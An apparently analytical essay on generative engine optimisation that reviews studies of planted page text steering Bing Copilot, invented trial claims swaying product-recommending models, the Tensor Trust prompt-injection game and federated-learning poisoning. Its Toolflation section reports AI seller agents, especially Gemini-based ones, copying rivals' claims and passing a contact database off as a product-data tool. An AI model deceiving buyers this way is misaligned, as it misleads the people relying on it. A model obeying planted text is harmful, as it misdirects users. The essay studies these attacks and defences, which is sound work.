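Alder, Birch and Cedar can build their agents on any models they like, but if they sell through one marketplace, its model compares all the listings their agents write and chooses among them. The agents may never exchange a message.

Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, is the practice of writing text so that a language model will select, cite or recommend it. It follows on from search engine optimisation, which does the same for ordinary search results. A search assistant built on a language model turns a user's request into a query for a conventional search engine, then reads the pages or excerpts that come back before it answers. An agent that needs a tool reads the tools' descriptions in much the same way. In both cases the sellers have written most of the evidence, and the model often has no means of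 checking it. A page can reach the model without ranking highly. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* found that half of its searches for popular queries on Microsoft's Bing Copilot brought in at least one page ranked below tenth.

A seller in this position relies on the model only as a judge, and needs its choices to stay good enough that customers keep following them. Hu's game covers two such sellers. With many sellers, it also matters how quickly the gain from manipulation disappears as others manipulate the model too, and whether the model's choices get worse for customers.

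### When rivals copy the trick

The earliest of these experiments, in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, used live products. The researchers put up web pages for invented cameras and asked Bing Copilot to recommend one. With planted text on one camera's page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as a comparable one. Bing had recommended both cameras every time before the attack, so the whole gap came from Bing recommending the rival less often. When the invented cameras competed with well-known brands, planted text raised their recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

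The researchers then had four listings compete, varied how many of them used manipulation, and found a four-player prisoner's dilemma. A seller could raise its own rate by manipulating, no matter how many others already did. But every product's rate fell as manipulation spread, and all of them ended up lower than when nobody manipulated.

Every seller could lose, because a search assistant may recommend several products or none. Claude 3 Opus, faced with several manipulated pages, often declined to recommend anything. When choosing among news plug-ins, it went back to one without manipulation or chose none.

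Retaliation would be difficult in this setting because a victim might not know whom to punish. Text planted on an unrelated page could also promote one news source and suppress the others. This worked on Bing at most 25% of the time, but in 80% of the successful cases the answer never mentioned the page that carried the text.

*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested a tactic much closer to Alder's invented test report. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash each had to recommend one product from lists of ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and ingredients. Each list had one product from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. Some descriptions, though never the known brand's, claimed that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a clinical trial had confirmed its effects. There was no trial, and the descriptions contained no hidden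 instructions.

| Invented brands making the claim | Known brand's share | Share of each brand making the claim | All invented brands together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% | 24.6% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% | 6.2% |

The payoff falls much faster than it would if the brands split the first one's gain. Nine brands dividing 80.2% would get 8.9% each, but they got 0.7%. Once every unknown brand cites a trial, the claim no longer sets any of them apart, and the models go back to recommending the known brand. When some unknown brands made the claim, those that didn't received none of 1,414 recommendations.

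Chu and Hou describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, but their figures don't quite fit one. When nobody makes the claim, the unknown brands get nothing (R = 0). When only one makes it, that brand gets 0.802 (T) and the others get 0 (S). When all of them make it, the figure is 0.007 (Q). Joint manipulation is therefore very slightly better for these brands than joint restraint, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would be worse. They do lose compared with having only one manipulator, but that comparison doesn't define the game. The known brand ends up worse off, and the experiment gave it no chance to respond.

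A payoff of 0.007 is also so small that even a modest cost could cancel it. Suppose inventing a trial carries a legal risk worth 2% of the market. A sixth brand, which gets 4.1%, would still profit from making the claim, but a ninth would not. The number of manipulators would settle between six and eight, as in the markets described earlier where manipulation pays less as it spreads.

The model can return to the known brand only if it sees that brand. In a smaller test, software first shortlisted five of the ten products by how closely their text matched the request. The known brand never appeared on the shortlist when nobody made the claim, and appeared in only 6.1% of trials when one rival did. The claim barely affected a product's chance of being shortlisted, but it did affect the model's choice from the shortlist. Chu and Hou didn't test this set-up with several manipulators, so the recovery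 to 93.8% may not carry over to search assistants that filter products first.

Customers lost nothing measurable here because the products were identical. But in one-to-one comparisons, the invented trial was as persuasive as an extra 0.17 stars in a product's rating, so it could outweigh a small but real difference in quality.

### Sellers that nobody told to exaggerate

In those experiments the researchers wrote the manipulative text, but in *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) AI agents wrote it, in a market for real tools. The market had ten popular data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, all from Apify, an online store for such software. Buyers had 360 questions for each platform, each about a single fact, such as a product's price or an account's follower count. Before opening the market, the researchers ran every tool on every product and account to find out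 which questions it could answer. The two best Amazon tools could answer 92% and 83% of the questions, and four of the ten could answer none. A buyer choosing at random would succeed 28% of the time, and one always choosing a suitable tool would succeed 98% of the time.

Each tool had a seller agent, which saw a sample of the tool's real output, every rival's current description, and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the last round. Its objective was to be selected more often in the next round, and its instructions didn't mention honesty. It had 19 chances to rewrite its description of up to 300 characters. The buyer agents saw only the descriptions, in random order, and had to pick one tool for each question. One buyer ran on Claude Opus 5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model, and the researchers tried five models.

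Tang and colleagues count false claims in two ways. A claim is unsupported if the fact is missing from the sample output the seller saw, so this count measures honesty. A claim counts as overclaimed if the tool returns that fact for fewer than half of the products, so this count measures accuracy. The two can differ. If the sample includes a product's brand but the tool finds the brand for only ten of the thirty products, a seller that advertises brand data is inaccurate but not dishonest.

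Under all five models, the descriptions came to claim more than the vendors' originals, including facts that the tools rarely returned. The researchers call this toolflation, by analogy with monetary inflation. On Amazon, the average number of overclaimed facts rose from 0.4 in the originals to between 0.9 and 1.6 by the last five rounds under four of the models, and to 5.6 under the fifth, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. (Most of the researchers work at Google.) The next table shows the effects on Amazon, with ranges covering the two buyers.

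| Who wrote the descriptions | Unsupported claims per description | Best tool's share of choices | Buyer success |
|---|---|---|---|
| the vendors | 0.5 | 63% | 87–89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 70% | 91–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5–0.7 | 49% | 83–93% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 47% | 89–94% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6 | 21% | 87–90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.1–4.9 | 11% | 29–31% |

The first four models did buyers little harm because their sellers mostly added facts that their own samples contained. A specific and largely true list helps a buyer tell capable tools apart. In 11 of the 16 markets with these sellers, buyers were more successful than with the vendors' own descriptions. Tools that could answer almost nothing received at most 18 of the 7,200 choices in any of these markets. The best tool still lost customers under DeepSeek, but they went to other tools that worked.

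Gemini's sellers copied the facts listed in the most popular descriptions, whether or not their own tools supplied them. About half of what they claimed was missing from their samples. The descriptions grew so alike that buyers chose the first tool listed 61–79% of the time, which was close to choosing at random because the order was random. Average success fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram, where random choice would have given 35%.

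One of the Amazon tools is a database of sellers' contact details, which can't answer any of the questions. In one market, its Gemini agent began by describing it accurately, and no buyer chose it. By the sixth round, the agent was presenting it as a tool for collecting product data, and buyers later chose it up to 53 times in a round. The agent twice went back to describing a contact database, and both times buyers stopped choosing it until the agent copied the product tools again.

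All the sellers faced the same incentive, so the difference in severity must have come from the models and the software they ran in. Economic theory would predict the Gemini outcome for every model. If a claim costs nothing, nobody checks it, and every seller wants to be chosen, good and bad sellers will make the same claims and buyers will learn nothing from them. Only the agents' own restraint prevented this with the other four models.

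The researchers added that restraint with one sentence telling Gemini's sellers to claim only what their tools return. Buyers then succeeded 94% of the time on Amazon in rounds 5 to 9, compared with 41% without it. But each vendor writes its own agent's instructions, and the owner of a weak tool has a reason to leave that sentence out. The owner also has a reason to choose a model that exaggerates. With the same buyer, the contact database ended with no customers when any of the other four models sold it, and all four described it accurately.

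No market mixed seller models, so we don't know what one exaggerating seller would earn among restrained rivals (T) or what one restrained seller would earn among exaggerators (S). The contact database's two returns to honesty are only a hint about S, because a tool that can't answer the questions should get no customers anyway.

### Does it matter if buyer and seller run on the same model?

Two of the seller models also ran the buyers, so the data allow a rough check of whether text from a buyer's own model misleads it more. The table shows how often each buyer succeeded in the last five rounds.

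| | Buyer on Claude | Buyer on GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, sellers on Claude | 92% | 91% |
| Amazon, sellers on GPT | 92% | 83% |
| Instagram, sellers on Claude | 92% | 78% |
| Instagram, sellers on GPT | 89% | 92% |

Comparing the average of the two same-model pairs with the average of the two mixed pairs removes any general difference between the buyers or between the sellers. On Amazon, buyers succeeded 87.5% of the time with sellers that used the same model and 91.5% with sellers that used the other model. On Instagram, they succeeded 92% of the time with same-model sellers and 83.5% with the others. The best tool's share was lower in same-model pairs on both platforms, by about 24 points on Amazon and 12 on Instagram. However, much of the Amazon gap comes from one market, where the GPT buyer chose that tool only 8% of the time.

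This is a weak test, because sellers on Claude and GPT exaggerated too little for a shared weakness to make much difference. Sellers on Gemini would be a better test, but no buyer ran on Gemini. Their descriptions hurt both buyers almost equally, with success rates of 31% and 29% on Amazon and 40% each on Instagram. So the exploit didn't depend on a shared base model. It may not even have depended on a flaw in either buyer's reasoning, since no reader could pick the right tool from ten descriptions with much the same content.

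### Rewarding what sellers deliver

A marketplace usually has more information than its buyers because it can record what happens after each choice. Tang and colleagues suggest showing buyers a record of what each tool has returned. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in a simulation.

The simulated market has 100 websites, each with an agent that submits a short profile. A user's agent reads the profiles, chooses a few websites to consult, and writes an answer citing documents from them. It can't see any documents until it has chosen. The simulation replays 4,675 real search requests over 60 days. Ninety of the websites never change their profiles. The other ten may rewrite theirs after each day, using their records of which requests they received and which of their documents the answers cited.

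Guo and colleagues measure each website's exposure by its share of the citations in an answer, with earlier citations weighted more. They score the quality of the agent's choices from 0 to 100 by how closely its top five websites match the best possible five. Rewriting raised the ten websites' exposure by 48.6% and lowered the quality score by 1.25 points.

The market then settled there. In the first third of the run, the ten websites changed their claims 38.9% of the times they could. In the last 20 days, they did so only 2.5% of the time. The researchers call this a harmful approximate equilibrium, but the measure shows only that the websites had nearly stopped changing their claims. It doesn't rule out that they could have done better. In a shorter test, the ten websites multiplied their exposure by 2.38 when they used planted instructions instead of ordinary rewriting.

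The loss in quality was small, partly because the websites had little freedom to lie. They could add at most eight phrases, all copied from requests they had received or from titles of their own documents. Without the eight-phrase limit, the loss was 2.23 points. The loss also varied by chance, and was 0.40 and 1.15 points in two more runs with the limit.

The researchers' remedy, Delivery-Evidence Credit, has two parts. Before the user's agent chooses, "Credit" looks for similar past requests where an answer cited a website's documents, and adds one such record to that website's profile. After the agent chooses, "Withhold" removes any website that has rewritten its profile and that the agent has chosen at least twice for similar requests without ever citing it. Withhold can then add one replacement from the agent's next choices if an earlier answer has cited it.

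For example, a user asked about the history of golf tourism in Spain. The agent chose Academia.edu, whose rewritten profile mentioned research and sustainability. The agent had chosen that website for similar requests before but had never used what the website sent. Withhold replaced Academia.edu with the Guardian, which had supplied a cited article for an earlier request about golf courses in Spain.

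| | Quality of choices | Exposure of the ten websites, per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| nobody rewrites | 51.91 | 5.11 |
| ten websites rewrite | 50.66 | 7.60 |
| with Withhold only | 50.87 | 7.14 |
| with Credit only | 52.06 | 6.36 |
| with both | 52.80 | 7.34 |

With both parts, the choices were better than when nobody rewrote, and the ten websites kept about 90% of the exposure they had gained. Withhold did little by itself, because removing a bad choice helps only if there is evidence for a better one.

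Credit for delivery also changed what the websites wrote. A website collects records only from the requests it receives, so if Withhold stops it from receiving requests on a subject where it never delivers, its records grow only on other subjects. A profile has room for only a few claims, so its next rewrite includes more claims about subjects with a record of success. By the end, the share of claims with no past delivery behind them was 43.8% lower than under rewriting alone. When the researchers gave the user's agent only the profiles, without the attached records or removals, profiles written under the remedy still produced choices 2.47 points better than those written without it.

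The results were less favourable when manipulation was more common. In 30-day runs, quality fell from 52.61 to 51.01 when ten websites rewrote, and to 50.15 when thirty did. With thirty, the remedy raised quality to 53.49, but those websites kept only about 42% of the exposure they had gained.

A seller could also try to defeat the remedy by putting a false claim in its original profile. Withhold applies only to websites that have changed that profile, so it would miss the claim, as would Xu and colleagues' method. The seller would still need real deliveries to earn Credit, but a delivery counts when the model cites it, so a doctored document that fools the model could earn credit too. When Guo and colleagues let the ten websites rewrite documents as well as profiles, the quality of the choices was 50.94 without the remedy and 51.97 with it. The remedy recovered about 60% of the loss, compared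 with more than all of it when only profiles could change.

These runs come closer to a shared reasoning procedure than the tool market does, because the websites' agents and the user's agent all ran on one model, DeepSeek V4-Flash. The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemini and with Qwen, again using one model for every role. Rewriting didn't lower the quality of choices on Qwen, so a shared model doesn't guarantee harm. No run mixed different models, so we can't tell whether sharing a model made the harm on DeepSeek worse.

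### Who bears the cost?

Whether sellers lose as a group depends largely on whether customers can decline to choose any of them. In Tang and colleagues' market, a buyer had to choose a tool for every question, so the sellers together made just as many sales when their descriptions had become useless. Manipulation only moved sales between sellers, largely from the best tool to tools that didn't work, and buyers bore the entire collective loss. In the website market, the total exposure in each answer is also fixed, so the ten websites gained exposure from the other ninety, which lost roughly 2.6% of their own. Users lost as well, mainly on requests where none of the ten had anything relevant to offer. Only the search assistants in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* could decline to recommend anything, and there the sellers lost as a group.

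Real customers would probably react to a tool market in which seven choices in ten fail. If they paid only for questions that a tool answered, the market would shrink to about a third of its former size on Amazon, from 320 paid questions out of 360 to about 108, and to about half on Instagram. The earlier examples of Hu's game assumed that the market would shrink to 0.4 of its size when two exploits succeeded together, which looks plausible, though no experiment here let buyers leave. Paying by results would also remove the contact database seller's reason to exaggerate, since the seller would earn nothing from buyers the database couldn't help.

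If sellers are paid each time the model chooses them, those with the least to offer have the least reason to keep its choices useful. The contact database would get no customers from an accurate ranking, and Chu and Hou's unknown brands would get none from a ranking based on familiar names. R is zero for these sellers, so they risk nothing by making the ranking unreliable. Alder, however, already sells seals without the invented report, and would lose some of those sales if customers left. It also buys motors, and would have to choose them from listings that had become just as unreliable.

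## Can a manipulator protect itself from its own exploit?

Alder may hope to keep the sales from its invented test report without buying bad motors or trusting its own false figures. It could track what it made up, repair its own agents, keep the weakness secret, leave the market before rivals respond, or stop using the model for its own decisions. Each protection blocks only some of the ways the exploit can harm Alder.

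### Keeping track of what is false

Alder knows that nobody tested its seals for 40,000 hours, so its planners can ignore that figure. It is harder to undo the figure's influence on everything else the model writes. In *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023) analyse a game in which a manipulator can undo the influence of its own manipulation exactly.

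In the game, rival firms pool their data to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the average life of a common type of bearing. Each firm runs its own tests and sends its estimate to a server, which returns the average. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar estimate the life at 40, 43 and 37 thousand hours, for an average of 40. If Alder reports 49 instead of 40, the server returns 43. Alder knows that adding 9 to one of three reports raised the average by 3, so it subtracts 3 to recover the honest average. Birch and Cedar can't do the same, because they don't know what Alder added.

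In the general model, a manipulator adds random noise to its report. Let v be the expected squared error of one firm's own estimate, N the number of firms, and A the total variance of the noise that a firm's rivals add. A cautious firm can mix the average with its own estimate. If it removes its own noise from the average and then gives its own estimate a weight of β, its expected squared error is

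(1 − β)²(v/N + A/N²) + β²v + 2β(1 − β)v/N.

The last term is there because the average includes the firm's own estimate. The firm's own noise isn't in the expression, so adding it never makes the firm less accurate. The next table uses three firms, with v = 9 and a noise variance of 81 for each firm that distorts its report.

| | Alder's squared error | Birch's and Cedar's |
|---|---|---|
| nobody distorts | 3 | 3 |
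| Alder distorts, the others trust the average | 3 | 12 |
| Alder distorts, the others are cautious | 3 | 6.6 |
| all distort, all are cautious | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| each firm works alone | 9 | 9 |

Trusting the average leaves Birch and Cedar worse off than if they had never joined. Caution helps only if they know roughly how much noise to expect.

A firm's payoff in this game is its rivals' average error minus λ times its own, where λ measures how much it cares about its own accuracy. Distorting is the dominant strategy as long as rivals give the average any weight. If λ is 1, every firm gets 0 whether all are honest or all distort, because each firm's extra error is another firm's gain. If λ is 2, each firm gets −3 when all are honest and −7.5 when all distort, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Without a limit on the noise, firms always have a reason to add more, until the average is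 worthless.

Dorner and colleagues use payments to restore honesty. Each firm pays C times the squared distance between its report and the average, and receives the average of what the other firms pay. In the example, Alder's noise raises its own expected payment by 36C. The noise also moves the average away from the honest reports, so Alder receives 9C more from the others, and its net cost is 27C. The harm to two trusting rivals is worth 9 to Alder, so Alder no longer gains from distorting its report if C is above 1/3. For N firms, the threshold is 1/((N − 1)² − 1). When everyone is honest, each firm expects to receive as much as it pays.

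The researchers point out that an honest firm with unusual data could face large payments, and that a large enough coalition could shift the average towards its own false reports. The payments also can't correct an error that all the firms share. If all three firms took their estimates from a language model that overrates bearings with numbered test reports, the firms' reports would agree and nobody would pay.

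Comparing each report with the other firms' average has become a common technique, according to *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025). *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) finds another reason to distort, which arises when participants care only about their own accuracy but have different data. In one example, four participants want a shared value to be 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and honest contributions produce 1.25. The first participant can move the value to about 0.94, closer to its ideal, by tripling its contribution. It has nothing to correct afterwards, because it wants the distorted result. If many participants exaggerate, however, they all end up with larger errors. Payments that balance out across the group bring them back close to honesty.

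### When the false part is hard to subtract

A manipulator can easily subtract its own distortion from a single average. This is harder in federated learning, where organisations train a shared model over many rounds without handing over their data, because an early distortion changes what everyone contributes later. In Dorner and colleagues' multi-round version, a firm can correct only for the noise it added in the last round.

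*FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025) measured how much accuracy manipulators can recover by keeping a private model. In its simulations, some of 50 participants damaged the shared model while cooperating on the private one. In one test on small photographs, with 40% of participants manipulating, the private model was right 52% of the time and the damaged shared model 41%. Without an attack, everyone would have had a model that was right 61% of the time. The manipulators did worse on these photographs than they would have done without an attack in all 36 combinations of three attacks, two shares of manipulators and six ways of merging contributions.

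A manipulator can also protect itself by erasing everyone else's contribution. *Power to the Clients* (Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) simulated five participants training a shared model, each with different kinds of photographs. When one participant took over the training, the model's accuracy on that participant's photographs rose from 39% to 74%, and its accuracy on everyone else's fell to zero. But the participant could have trained almost the same model alone. When all five tried to take over, the model didn't learn from anyone.

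Alder's parts guide is more like these trained models than like an average. Alder can cross out the 40,000 hours, but it can't easily work out how the guide's advice on replacing seals would have read without that figure. Alder's list of false claims also contains only its own, so if Cedar invents a report for its motors, the list won't help Alder correct for it.

### Repairing only Alder's agents

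Alder could instruct its buying agent to ignore report numbers it can't verify. Since Alder discovered the trick, it should be better able than Birch to block it.

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game that comes close to this situation. Each player wrote instructions telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to open an account only for someone who entered the right code. Players then tried to trick the same model into opening other players' accounts, so everyone depended on the model they were attacking. Players near the top of the rankings kept reusing their attacks on accounts with weak instructions, which shows that instructions can make a difference even when the model is the same.

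Players of the game produced more than 126,000 attacks and 46,000 defences. Toyer and colleagues don't report whether the best attackers also had the best defences, though the comparison is possible because their data identify the players. They did find that victims studied successful attacks on their own accounts and used the ideas to attack others, which spread the exploits.

A repair can also block too much. In the game, an account had to open for its owner, but some other models tested on the same task resisted more tricks partly because they also refused legitimate codes. If Alder's buyer becomes suspicious of every numbered report, it may turn down good motors whose reports are genuine.

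*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that knowledge of attacks helps defenders. OpenAI trained an attacking model and a varied group of defending models against each other, rewarding the attacker for finding failures and the defenders for resisting while still completing their tasks. Training against a strong attacker produced the most robust defenders, and OpenAI used the method to train GPT-5.6. However, if the developer of Alder's model removes the weakness, Birch's agents get the same protection and Alder loses its exploit.

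OpenAI's researchers say that robustness "remains far from solved". They warn that a model trained on a limited set of attacks can learn to resist those attacks but stay vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) models this formally, assuming that effort spent against one kind of attack protects only partly against others. For example, Alder might block invented test reports but still accept an invented safety certificate.

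A partial repair may make manipulation worthwhile. With the earlier numbers for Hu's game, an exploit that works 80% of the time gives Alder 0.3 more than restraint if Birch refrains. Suppose each success also reduces Alder's payoff by 1 because its own planners believe the false claim. Without a repair, the expected loss is 0.8, which outweighs the 0.3 gain. If a repair stops the planners from believing the claim in a fraction r of cases, the expected loss falls to 0.8(1 − r), and the exploit is better than restraint once r exceeds 62.5%. But no repair to Alder's agents can help if customers stop trusting the marketplace's ranking.

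### Keeping the weakness secret

If only Alder knows about the weakness, nobody else can use it against Alder. A government that keeps a flaw in widely used software as a weapon, as nations can in Moore and colleagues' game, also depends on secrecy to protect its own citizens. The same researchers, Friedman, Moore and Procaccia, argue in the policy paper *Cyber-sword v. cyber-shield* that the US government's duty to break into foreign systems can conflict with its duty to secure its own.

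How well secrecy protects a government depends on how soon someone else finds the same flaw. In a 2017 study for the RAND Corporation, researchers examined more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. On average, 6.9 years passed between the first private discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. Defense Daily reported that this made stockpiling a reasonable option. If the risk of disclosure were the same every month, it would be about 1.2%.

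In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found that 12.7% of the flaws in their data were discovered more than once, compared with earlier estimates of 1% to 9%. The rate ranged from 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser to 21.9% for its Android operating system. For both products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. Even at a modest rate, rediscovery can do a lot of damage if an agency keeps many flaws secret. In the first version of their paper, they estimated that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. That figure depends on a guess at how many flaws the National Security Agency was using.

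Ablon's RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, may understate the risk to someone who keeps a flaw secret, because it counts a collision only when someone else independently discovers the flaw and discloses it. If Birch finds the weakness and quietly uses it, the count won't include that discovery, yet this is the case Alder should fear most. The risk also grows with the number of rivals. If each of five rivals has an independent 10% chance of finding the weakness, the chance that at least one does is 41%.

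Alder's exploit is also harder to hide than a software flaw because it sits in a public listing. Anyone who notices Alder's sales rising can read the listing and imitate it. In Toyer and colleagues' game, one effective trick spread widely among players a few weeks after the launch. Even if the exploit stayed secret, Alder's own planners could still read the false claim.

AI may shorten the time a weakness stays private. OpenAI's attacking model found more successful attacks than human testers and also succeeded against models it hadn't trained with. A rival with a similar tool could search for weaknesses far faster than a person.

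Cryptography provides another hint. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, but both companies found theirs within a few months. They didn't say whether they had found the same ones. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, but warned that other laboratories are advancing too.

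The comparison with Alder is loose. Cryptography is a shared tool, not a shared reasoning procedure, and the companies disclosed the weaknesses to the government instead of exploiting them. They also withheld the exact timing of their discoveries, so we can't tell from the statement how long one company knew before the other did. Neither this case nor OpenAI's attacking model gives a new estimate to replace the 6.9 years.

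A weakness is also more worth reporting if others can easily find it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, argues that a report's value depends on how likely an attacker was to find the flaw before the developer's own experts could fix it. If Alder expects Birch to find the weakness soon, it gives up little by telling the model's developer now.

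### Acting first and leaving

Alder could use the exploit once and leave the marketplace before Birch retaliates. In Hu's game with the earlier numbers, Alder would earn 0.8 in the first round and then whatever it could get elsewhere. If another market pays w per round, this plan is worth 0.8 + δw/(1 − δ), where δ is Alder's discount factor. Staying honest is worth 0.5/(1 − δ), which is at least as much if

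δ ≥ 0.3/(0.8 − w).

| What Alder can earn elsewhere each round (w) | δ needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0.208 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |

Alder would earn 0.208 by staying while both firms manipulate. If it can't earn more than that elsewhere, leaving doesn't help. If it can earn 0.5, the same as it earned honestly, then it has no reason to hold back from manipulating, even if it is very patient. Firms that can sell elsewhere are therefore the hardest to deter.

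Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri simulated a related kind of betrayal. Two participants took over the shared model together. Then one of them turned on the other at a round it had chosen in advance and gained sole control. The researchers conclude that cooperation between manipulators is inherently unstable.

But only one firm can act first. If Birch's agent runs on the same model and sees the same opportunity, it may choose the same round, and both firms would then earn 0.208 that round instead of 0.8. A firm that expects a rival to act in the tenth round also has a reason to act in the ninth, and by the same logic in the eighth, so perhaps no firm will hold back for long.

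Leaving the marketplace also doesn't end all of Alder's dependence. The false seal life stays in the parts guide until someone removes it, and Alder's planners may still consult the guide. If Alder's buyer keeps shopping in the marketplace, it will face whatever tricks the remaining sellers have learned from Alder. A new marketplace may well use the same model to rank listings, and then Alder will have to compete with anyone else who uses the trick there.

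### Deciding by other means

Alder could run its buying agent on a different model or have its engineers test motors before it pays for them. A different model may still have the same weakness, since models from separate companies can share weaknesses if they were trained on the outputs of the same model. Toyer and colleagues tried three promising tricks from their game on three commercial chatbots. One trick worked reliably on all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than irrelevant text. Alder would need to test its own exploit on any new model, and that test would not cover tricks that only its rivals had found.

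A replacement protects Alder best if it reaches its answers on a different basis. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to new cryptographic standards, which rest on different mathematics and so don't have the weaknesses the two companies found. For Alder, the closest equivalent is probably a laboratory test of the motor. A second language model that reads the same listing still depends on what the seller wrote.

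Switching takes time, even for organisations with a strong reason to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish the change several years from now but moved the date up to the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving earlier. Independence can also make decisions less accurate. In the bearing example, a firm using only its own tests has a squared error of 9, compared with 3 if everyone pools their data honestly.

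That drawback helps keep firms honest, as a mistake in Dorner and colleagues' paper shows. For cases where payments are impossible, they had proposed that the server send noisier averages to firms whose reports look suspicious. Checking the proof with a language model revealed a missing assumption. A firm that ignores the average completely isn't harmed by the noise, so it can distort its reports without limit. The corrected result requires every firm to give the average some minimum weight, though a harsher penalty can make that minimum as small as the designer likes.

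Alder would be in the same position if it stopped using the model for its own decisions. A less reliable model would no longer lead Alder to buy bad motors, so Alder would have less reason to keep the model reliable. But Alder's sales would still depend on the model's ranking.

| Protection | What it can prevent | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of false claims | Alder's planners believing its own inventions | Alder can't work out how a claim changed the model's output, or the claim is a rival's |
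| Repairing only its own agents | Tricks that mislead Alder's buyer or planners | A rival varies the trick, the repair rejects too many honest listings, or the developer repairs the model for everyone |
| Secrecy | Rivals using the same weakness | A rival finds the weakness or copies Alder's listing, or Alder's own agents read the false claim |
| Acting first and leaving | Retaliation and the later loss of customers | Alder has no good market to move to, rivals act just as early, or Alder still reads the spoiled output |
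| Relying on another procedure | Errors in Alder's own decisions | The replacement has the same weakness or is much less accurate, or the old model still ranks Alder's listings |
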